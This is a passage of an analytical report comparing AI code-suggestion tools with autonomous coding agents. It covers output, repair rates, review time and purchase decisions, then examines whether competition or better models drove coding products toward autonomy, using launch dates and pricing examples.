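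| Output | Suggestions (adopted in 2022) | Supervised agents (2025) | Background agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Releases of finished software | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

Supervised agents roughly tripled the gain in commits and doubled the gain in releases. Most developers who adopt an agent keep their older tools, so the researchers treat the agents' gains as additional to those from suggestions. The figures for background agents include only work the agents submitted themselves.

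Differences in who adopted each tool exaggerate the agents' lead. Developers who adopted suggestions in 2022 averaged about 18 commits a week, compared with 6 for those who adopted agents, and less active developers gained more from every tool. Among the most active quarter of each group, who averaged more than 20 commits a week, the lead was smaller but still large, with suggestions raising commits by 21 percent and supervised agents by 62 percent.

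The lead in releases is less certain. Given the published standard errors, the gap of ten percentage points could be as small as one or as large as 20. The lead also varies by product. Releases rose 29 percent among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of Codex or Copilot's supervised agent, though the Copilot estimate has a wide margin of error. Copilot's suggestions raised commits by 36 percent and its supervised agent raised them by 43 percent, but these estimates are too close to tell apart.

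Developers may also adopt a tool just as they get busy, which would make any tool appear to increase their output. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect, while Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, was followed by 23 percent more commits. Even if Docker's whole increase came from developers adopting it as they got busy, subtracting those 23 points would leave supervised agents with a gain of 86 percent.

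The difference in the models' ages is harder to correct for. The suggestions in this study came from Copilot's 2022 model, and the agents ran on models from 2025. Code completion has improved since 2022, so a buyer choosing between suggestions and agents today would probably find a smaller gap.

### Why more code does not mean as much more software

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor A, output at the next grows by

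[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one's output, and ρ depends on how well extra output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the results for suggestions are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3.

Suggestions multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula predicts that this increase leads to 54 percent more files touched, 30 percent more commits and, three stages later, 9 percent more releases. The measured gains were 51, 36 and 10 percent. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code could raise output at the next stage by at most 59 percent, because people still have to organise and check the code.

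Supervised agents went well past that limit, with 187 percent more files touched, probably because an agent also does some of the later work, whereas a suggestion tool helps only with the typing. Doing that later work is probably the agents' most durable advantage, although the model is simple and the researchers fitted it to only five results.

Human work remains a limit. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises companies to move resources toward merging, releasing and maintaining software. Customer demand is another limit. New iPhone apps rose from at most 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but ratings for each month's new apps, a rough measure of use, did not rise with them. These data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where an agent's extra output might be worth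 more.

### When Cursor made its agent the default

Cursor's switch to an agent by default in early 2025 is another test, because it affected existing customers whether or not they had planned to use an agent. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, found that organisations then merged 39 percent more pull requests, with no sign that they had to fix or revert work more often, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. These customers already had Cursor's code completion, so the gain roughly measures what an agent adds to suggestions.

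Merged pull requests are a better measure than lines of code because they have at least passed whatever review the organisation required. But in Demirer and colleagues' data, pull requests grew about three times as much as releases.

The benefit also depended on who used the agent. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that more experienced developers were more likely to plan before asking for code, and that people who planned first accepted more of the agent's work. Inexperienced teams may therefore gain less from the same subscription.

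Sarkar later worked with Cursor on a study of 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, when two much stronger models came out. Melas-Kyriazi, in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, reports that weekly messages per user rose 44 percent, with complex requests growing 68 percent and simple ones 22 percent. Developers evidently wanted more from better agents. The study doesn't show how much more they produced, since people also send more messages when an agent gets something wrong. Requests about code review rose 51 percent, which is consistent with developers moving from writing code to checking it.

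### Trials from before and after agents

The first good evidence on suggestions came from randomised trials. In one, cited by Robbes and colleagues, 95 programmers did a single, self-contained task, building a small web server, and those with Copilot finished about 55 percent faster. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, reports a smaller gain of roughly 26 percent more output across three field experiments with developers.

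By contrast, experienced developers in a 2025 METR trial took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and AI was randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that some of the slowdown may have come from inexperience with the tool, since 44 percent of the developers had never used Cursor. Robbes and colleagues add that developers accepted only 44 percent of what the AI generated and spent 9 percent of their time waiting for it.

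Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools and 57 developers, and the slowdown seems to have disappeared. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for ten developers from the first trial and by 4 percent for the new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers more selective.

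METR's trials compared working with any AI to working with none, so they can't show whether an agent beats a suggestion tool. They do show how quickly a result can go out of date. Demirer and colleagues found the same among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. These adopters' gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. People who adopted Copilot's suggestions in 2022, when Copilot's underlying model did not change, saw no such rise.

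None of these studies covers the models on sale in December 2026. The results for METR's first trial and for Copilot's original suggestions come from models several generations old, and the newest productivity data end in March 2026. Newer models have probably widened the agents' lead in producing code. It is less clear that they have widened the lead in finished software, because people may still need as long to review the code.

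### Repairs after merging

A coding tool that saves time now is worth less if someone has to repair its work later. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 public projects between May 2025 and May 2026, recording when and why later commits changed or removed them.

Overall, developers and their tools did not change agent-written lines significantly more often than other lines, but they corrected bugs in agent-written lines at a 49 percent higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agent-written lines and 2.7 percent of the rest. These rates are per line, so if an agent uses more lines for the same feature, the difference in repair work per feature is larger. Agents also introduced serious security weaknesses at about one and a half times the human rate.

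The human-written code in this comparison includes code written with suggestions, so the comparison is roughly between agents and everything less autonomous. Some of the "human" code may also have come from agents that developers didn't credit. Xia and Miller expect such hidden use of AI to make the differences look smaller than they are.

Review seems to reduce the maintenance that agent-written code needs. For each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, agent-written code needed about 6 percent more maintenance relative to human-written code, though projects that skip review more often may differ in other ways too. Agents did close to half of the bug fixing in code they had written, so people did not do all of the extra repair work.

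Agents can also leave developers understanding their own code less well. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that made them write the code themselves. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. Understanding was better when the agent wrote simpler code. Most chat assistants on the market will usually write code for the user to copy, so they may protect understanding less well than the study's chatbot.

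### When reviewing takes longer than the agent saves

A task that takes 60 minutes by hand would take about 48 minutes if suggestions raise output by 26 percent, as in the field experiments. Those 48 minutes include the time spent judging suggestions. Robbes and colleagues cite a study in which developers spent 22 percent of their time evaluating Copilot's suggestions and 14 percent writing new code.

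With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes describing the task and 15 minutes reviewing and testing the result. If the work is good, the task is finished in 20 minutes. If it isn't, the developer throws it away and starts again with suggestions, for a total of 68 minutes. When the agent succeeds with probability p, the average time is

20 + (1 − p) × 48 minutes

This is less than 48 minutes when p is above 20/48, or about 42 percent. In general, the agent is the better choice when its success rate is higher than the time spent describing the task and reviewing the result, divided by the time the task takes with suggestions.

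| Task | Time with suggestions | Time to describe | Time to review | Success rate the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 63% |
| One-hour task, light review | 48 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 21% |
| One-hour task, normal review | 48 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 42% |
| One-hour task, thorough review | 48 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 73% |
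| Full-day feature | 381 minutes | 20 minutes | 90 minutes | 29% |

A suggestion tool is the better buy for someone who mostly makes small changes, or whose code needs slow, careful review. An agent is better for large tasks, provided it doesn't fail at them much more often.

Repairs and waiting raise the required success rate. If each accepted change later needs an average of 8 more minutes of repairs than the developer's own work would, the agent in the one-hour example has to succeed half the time. If the developer waits 10 minutes for the agent with nothing else to do, the agent has to succeed 63 percent of the time. The agent's running cost matters less with a model such as Sonnet 5.5, since an average task on Cursor's benchmark costs less than $1.50, the price of a minute and a half of a developer's time at $60 an hour.

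FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. At that success rate, the agent in the one-hour example saves time only if review takes less than about 19 minutes. This estimate is pessimistic because everyday tasks may be easier than the benchmark's, and a developer can often ask the agent to correct a mistake instead of starting over.

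Agents look best under light review, which halves the success rate they need in the example. But a developer who reviews less also catches fewer failures, and the missed ones have to be repaired later. Of the 6,819 accepted agent pull requests that Cynthia and colleagues examined, only 1,501 (22 percent) had any review comments. Some reviewers surely read the code and had nothing to add. Still, Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agents are larger than those by people alone, so they should take longer to check.

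### Whether buyers can see the difference

A manager who judges tools by how much code they produce will greatly overestimate what agents are worth. Demirer and colleagues found that with supervised agents, lines of code rose 37 times as much as releases. Yet many companies talk about code volume. Xia and Miller cite a survey of more than 200 technology decision-makers in which 67 percent said that agents wrote over half of their organisation's code each week, but that figure doesn't measure whether the organisation delivers more.

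Developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. Those in METR's first trial expected AI to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster, but it had actually made them slower. An employer who relied on their opinion would have paid for a tool that slowed them down.

Developers are better at telling which tasks suit AI than at estimating its total gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's second trial, estimates that AI saved 12 percent of the time on tasks developers had predicted it would shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall. Someone with both kinds of tool could therefore get more from them by choosing between them for each task.

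Workers' own estimates of their total gains from AI remain very high. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People who used Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

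Buyers also see the benefits of an agent sooner than the drawbacks. Code appears within minutes, while the bug fixes that Xia and Miller counted were still accumulating after six months. A company that tries an agent for a month will miss most of those fixes. To measure the value properly, it would have to give agents to some teams and only suggestions to others, then compare finished work and repairs over at least six months.

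Studies by Sarkar and by Demirer and colleagues both found real gains from agents over suggestions, so fashion, subsidies and orders to use agents probably don't explain the whole shift. But when buyers can't measure those gains well, all three can push adoption further than the gains justify, especially among teams that mostly make small changes or need slow reviews.

Agents may also be worth having because they reduce developers' effort, a benefit that measures of output don't capture. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The employer, who usually pays, benefits from the reduced effort only if it leads to better work or makes developers more willing to stay.

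## Whether competition is what drives products toward autonomy

The makers of all the suggestion tools and chat assistants described so far have added an agent, except Kite, which closed before agents arrived. Competition may have forced them to, or better models may have let them all build agents at about the same time. The launch dates suggest that better models made agents possible and that competition probably sped up their release, but the public record can't show how much each contributed.

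The argument that competition drives products toward autonomy goes like this:

1. A more autonomous rival offers buyers more.
2. Buyers notice this and can switch cheaply.
3. A constrained product cannot keep them by being cheaper, more reliable or safer.
4. Its maker must therefore add autonomy or lose its buyers.

### Whether the argument holds

When the first autonomous agents appeared, they were no more useful to most buyers than less autonomous tools. Wu (2024) reports in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin resolved 13.86 percent of a sample of issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. That was seven times the previous best result, but Devin failed on about six issues in seven. At that success rate, the one-hour task used earlier to compare the tools would take an average of 61 minutes with an agent and 48 with suggestions.

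Agents have improved much since then and now raise output more than suggestions do, though the gain is less clear for small fixes and for code that needs slow review. Buyers may be paying for a better model and tolerating the autonomy that comes with it. The two are hard to separate, because a model that can finish hours of work is of little use if it can only propose the next line. But an agent that asks before each action would also give buyers the better model, so the gain in output supports adding an agent more strongly than it supports removing approvals.

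Buyers notice new agents, but awareness doesn't always lead to use. JetBrains found that awareness of Codex rose from 27 to 65 percent of developers between January and the summer of 2026, and its use also rose sharply. Awareness of Antigravity, Google's agent product, rose from 29 to 47 percent while its use stayed flat, and Cursor lost users even as more developers heard of it.

Most of this movement was between products that all had agents, so it shows that developers switch readily, but not that they switch to get more autonomy. Price can matter more than autonomy. InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* quotes a developer who had spent $2,000 a week on premium models in Cursor, then moved to Claude Code and reported getting as much done for a tenth of the price.

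Switching also gets harder over time. In *Cursor vs Claude Code vs Codex*, van der Lee (2026) describes trying ChatGPT, Codex's cloud tasks, Cursor and Claude Code before going back to Cursor, and warns that each new habit makes it harder to switch. But developers can add a second tool without giving up the first, so a new agent can spread more easily, and it can grow without taking subscribers from older products.

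The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a constrained product can't compete on price. Suppose a suggestion tool costs $3 a month to run and an agent costs $25, and a developer would pay up to $30 a month for the suggestion tool or $40 for the agent. If the agent sells at cost, the developer comes out $15 ahead. The suggestion tool's maker can keep this customer and still make a profit by charging any price between $3 and $15.

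Economists call such products vertically differentiated. Buyers all agree which one does more but differ in how much they will pay for the difference, so the lesser product can survive by being cheaper. In the example, the agent is worth $10 more to the developer but costs $22 more to run.

Suppose the agent's vendor accepts a loss and charges $10. The developer then gains $30 from using the agent, and the suggestion tool would have to be free to match that. Subsidised agents can therefore eliminate a constrained product that would have survived if every vendor had charged enough to cover its costs. Cheaper models can have the same effect without a subsidy. At list prices, the 60 agent sessions in the earlier billing example cost less than $3 on Haiku 5.5.

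Reliability and safety protect a suggestion-only or chat-only assistant less than a low price does, because an agent vendor can copy both advantages by including suggestions and an approval setting.

Even if all three premises hold, a maker that adds an agent may still lose buyers, as GitHub Copilot and Cursor did. A maker could instead accept a smaller business or sell the company. None of the makers examined here refused to add an agent and then kept its product on sale for years, so we don't know whether a product without one would have survived.

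### Who launched an agent first

If competition from agent-first products forced the older companies to act, the older companies should have moved second. Mostly they didn't.

| Date | Launch | Product began as |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024 | Devin, early access | Agent |
| 29 April 2024 | Copilot Workspace, preview | Extension of a suggestion tool |
| 13 November 2024 | Windsurf, with the agent Cascade | Successor to a suggestion tool |
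| 24 November 2024 | Early agent in Cursor | Editor with suggestions |
| 6 February 2025 | Copilot agent mode, preview | Suggestion tool |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code, preview | Agent |
| April 2025 | Codex for the command line | Agent |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex in the cloud, preview | Agent |
| 19 May 2025 | Copilot's background agent, preview | Suggestion tool |
| 20 May 2025 | Jules, public beta | Agent |
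| 14 July 2025 | Kiro, preview | Agent |
| 18 November 2025 | Antigravity, preview | Agent |

Codeium and Cursor released agents about three months before Anthropic did. GitHub's agent mode came out on 6 February 2025 (TestingCatalog, *New agent mode in GitHub Copilot lets developers delegate coding tasks*, 2025), 18 days before Claude Code on 24 February (Willison, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025). Claude Code, Codex and the Jules beta therefore can't be what first pushed these companies toward agents.

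Devin could have pushed these products toward autonomy, since it came before all of their public releases. But GitHub had already given an early look at Copilot Workspace at its 2023 conference, months before Devin. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub elevates the generative AI coding experience with Copilot Workspace* (2024) covers the preview that followed in April. Workspace planned a change and wrote the code, but the developer could edit every part of the plan, so it was a cautious early step. GitHub didn't open it to all paying Copilot customers until 30 December (GitHub, 2024). The agent mode that followed went further because it could also infer tasks the developer hadn't specified.

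In May 2025, OpenAI, GitHub and Google released background agents within five days of each other. None of them could have built an agent in that time in response to the others. GitHub had shown its version in February under the codename Project Padawan, and Google had first shown Jules in December 2024 (Korevec, 2025, *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*). The Jules beta also opened during Google's annual developer conference, which may explain its date.

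None of this rules out rivalry. Codeium and Cursor were competing with each other when they released agents 11 days apart, and a company can respond to a product it expects as well as to one already on sale. GitHub showed Project Padawan months early, which gave customers a reason to wait for it. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) says that the first cloud version couldn't accept images or let a developer correct the agent while it worked. Companies may release unfinished products because they are in a hurry, though previews also bring useful feedback. When Copilot's background agent arrived, The Letter Two's *The New GitHub Copilot Agent Doesn’t Just Help You Code* (2025) named nine companies with similar products.

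Kiro and Antigravity look more like responses to competitors. Amazon and Google already sold coding assistants, but both launched a separate product after Cursor became popular. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity*, first took Google's product for "yet another VS Code fork Cursor clone", but found it more interesting on a closer look. Google's introductory video featured Kevin Hou, a product engineer who had worked at Windsurf.

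### Other explanations

Four other explanations could account for some or all of the shift, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Better models made agents possible for everyone | Launches follow new models, whatever a company's market position |
| Model owners earn more when customers use more tokens | Model owners lead, and companies that pay for model use hold back |
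| Vendors sold agents below cost | Use falls once customers pay the full cost |
| Managers ordered adoption | Few developers take up agents by choice |

The launch dates best fit the explanation that better models drove products toward autonomy. Claude Code arrived with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cloud Codex with codex-1, and Antigravity with Gemini 3. Google's launch text, reproduced in TechSpot's *Google Antigravity*, presents the product as a response to a "step-change" in what the model could do. Cursor's staff gave a similar account to Latent Space. They had used early cloud agents mainly for small changes to text, and moved on to whole features once an agent could run and test its work on its own computer. One of them said the models hadn't been good enough for this even six months earlier.

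Model companies have an interest in crediting their models for the move toward autonomy, and rivalry affects when they release those models. Smith (2025) notes in *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained* that Gemini 3 came less than a week after a new model from OpenAI. Technical progress and competition therefore overlap. If rivalry between laboratories produces better models sooner, it also produces agents sooner, even if the makers of coding tools never respond to one another.

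Revenue from tokens doesn't explain who released agents first. Codeium and Cursor did so before Anthropic or OpenAI, even though heavier use raised their costs. In its launch post, now hosted by Cognition, Codeium called serving the full product "a meaningful jump up in operating cost". Model owners don't always gain from heavier use either, since many of their subscribers pay a flat fee. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic gave another motive for launching Claude Code, to learn how developers used Claude and improve later models.

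Low prices helped agents spread. Google's Jules beta was free, and Google (2025) offered Antigravity free to individuals. OpenAI included cloud Codex in existing subscriptions for the first few weeks. But spending on agents kept growing after Copilot, Cursor and Devin moved to usage charges, which suggests that low prices weren't the main attraction. Free launches are also a normal way to compete for users, so they aren't evidence against competition.

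Managers' orders can explain some later adoption, such as at Coinbase, but not the early interest. Singh reports in *One year of Kiro* that more than 100,000 developers tried Kiro within five days of its preview. Employers probably didn't arrange that so quickly, though trying a product doesn't mean using it every day. Codeium first offered Windsurf to individuals and asked its enterprise customers to wait until it was stable.

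Better models are therefore the most convincing explanation for when agents became available. Low prices and employers' orders help explain how widely agents spread. Rivalry probably affected the release dates and the prices.

### Agent products that added human control

Several products that began as agents launched with controls or added them later, which suggests that competition does not push products only toward more autonomy.

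Swaminathan and Singh argue in *Introducing Kiro* that prompting an agent until the software works leaves no record of the decisions behind it. Kiro therefore uses written specifications to settle the requirements and design before the agent starts work. In *Kiro is generally available*, Swaminathan and Ilinca wrote that the rest of the industry had accepted planning as the right way to work with agents. By then Kiro also had checkpoints for undoing an agent's changes.

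But AWS soon added more autonomy. In *Introducing Kiro autonomous agent*, Seaman announced an agent that works independently and keeps its context between interactions. By late 2026, posts on the Kiro blog covered an autonomous mode, agents that run for days, a sandbox that limits their commands, and an extension for ordinary VS Code.

Planning can allow more autonomy. Cursor describes long-running agents that plan first and then finish difficult work without human intervention. One of its employees told Latent Space that detailed planning reduced the problems caused by vague requests. A developer who approves a good plan can leave the agent alone for longer, so a planning step is poor evidence that a product has become more constrained.

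Some agent products also include an editor that suggests code. Antigravity launched with an editor that had code completion and a separate view for managing agents. Devin began as a standalone agent, and Product Hunt's *Windsurf* lists a version from April 2026 that put Devin inside the Windsurf editor.

Usage limits mostly ration computing power. GitHub (2025) gave Copilot Pro subscribers 300 premium requests a month and added rate limits because of high demand. Cursor offered its long-running agents only on its Ultra, Teams and Enterprise plans. These rules limit how much work agents do, but agents can still work as independently as before within those limits.

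Cursor directly restricted autonomy in early 2026 by preventing cloud agents from starting more cloud agents. An employee told Latent Space that this might change, and in September Cursor launched Projects, in which one agent can delegate to thousands of others. The restriction looks more like a temporary precaution than a response to demand for control.

Vendors seem to be converging on a similar range of autonomy. OpenAI predicted in May 2025 that working alongside an agent and delegating to it would merge into a single workflow. By November 2026, van der Lee found that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor overlapped in where developers could work and where the agent could run.

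Some of them, however, split that range across separate interfaces instead of putting it into one adjustable product. Google made the agent manager in Antigravity 2.0 a standalone application, separate from the editor. Amazon offers Kiro as an editor for hands-on work, a web version for more autonomous work and a phone app for following that work. One commenter quoted by InfoQ thought that combining the two styles always frustrates half the users, because delegation works best in the background and editing needs precise control. If that is right, a specialist editor could appeal to those users, but Google and Amazon can also serve them by offering a second interface.

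Competitive pressure is compatible with products converging on adjustable autonomy. Vendors can add manual modes to keep cautious customers while making the default more autonomous, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. A product's most autonomous setting, its default and its most restrictive setting can change separately, so it makes little sense to ask whether the product as a whole has become more autonomous.

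### A claim that evidence could refute

"Competition reliably pushes products toward autonomy" is too vague to test unless "reliably" has a number and a deadline. One testable version has two parts:

- Within two years of a rival's first agent, at least nine in ten of the constrained products still on sale will have an agent of their own or from the same company.
- A product that refuses will lose at least a quarter of its paying users in the following year, even if it charges less.

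The products covered here satisfy the first part: all eight, excluding Kite, had an agent or a companion product with one within two years of Devin's launch. But thresholds are easy to fit to known results, so the claim needs to be tested on new cases. Cursor's Projects could provide one. If fewer than nine in ten major agent vendors offer something similar by September 2028, this version of the claim fails for that step in autonomy. The second part remains untested because none of these vendors refused to offer an agent.

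Even if every vendor added an agent, that wouldn't show that competition was the cause, since better models could also have led them to do it. Separating the two explanations requires comparing products that have similar models but face different amounts of competition. Tools for disconnected networks come close, because few vendors sell agents there but many can use the same downloadable models. If competition matters, these tools should gain autonomy later than cloud products running models of similar quality. The comparison would have to account for buyers on such networks being more cautious.

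Another test is possible when a laboratory releases a new model to all coding tools on the same day. Every vendor then gets the same technical opportunity, but only some have recently lost customers. If rivalry drives products toward autonomy, those vendors should release a more autonomous mode sooner than the others. If the timing is unrelated to customer losses, technical progress is the better explanation.

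OpenAI's planned withdrawal from Cursor could have tested the reverse case, in which one product loses access to some models while its rivals stay the same. The companies reached a new agreement, but the test would have been weak anyway because, by Truell's account, OpenAI's models handled little of Cursor's traffic. Cursor also already offered Grok 4.5, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, and it had time to prepare because OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract provided for.

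Vendors' internal records would be more direct evidence. Plans for an agent that predate any rival's launch would suggest that the vendor wasn't simply reacting to competitors, while cancellation surveys in which customers said they left for a more autonomous product would suggest that it was. Tools that large companies build only for their own staff would also help, because they don't compete for buyers. If those tools became more autonomous at the same time as commercial products, better models would be enough to explain the shift. Competition would look much more important if the internal tools lagged by a year or more despite using the same models.
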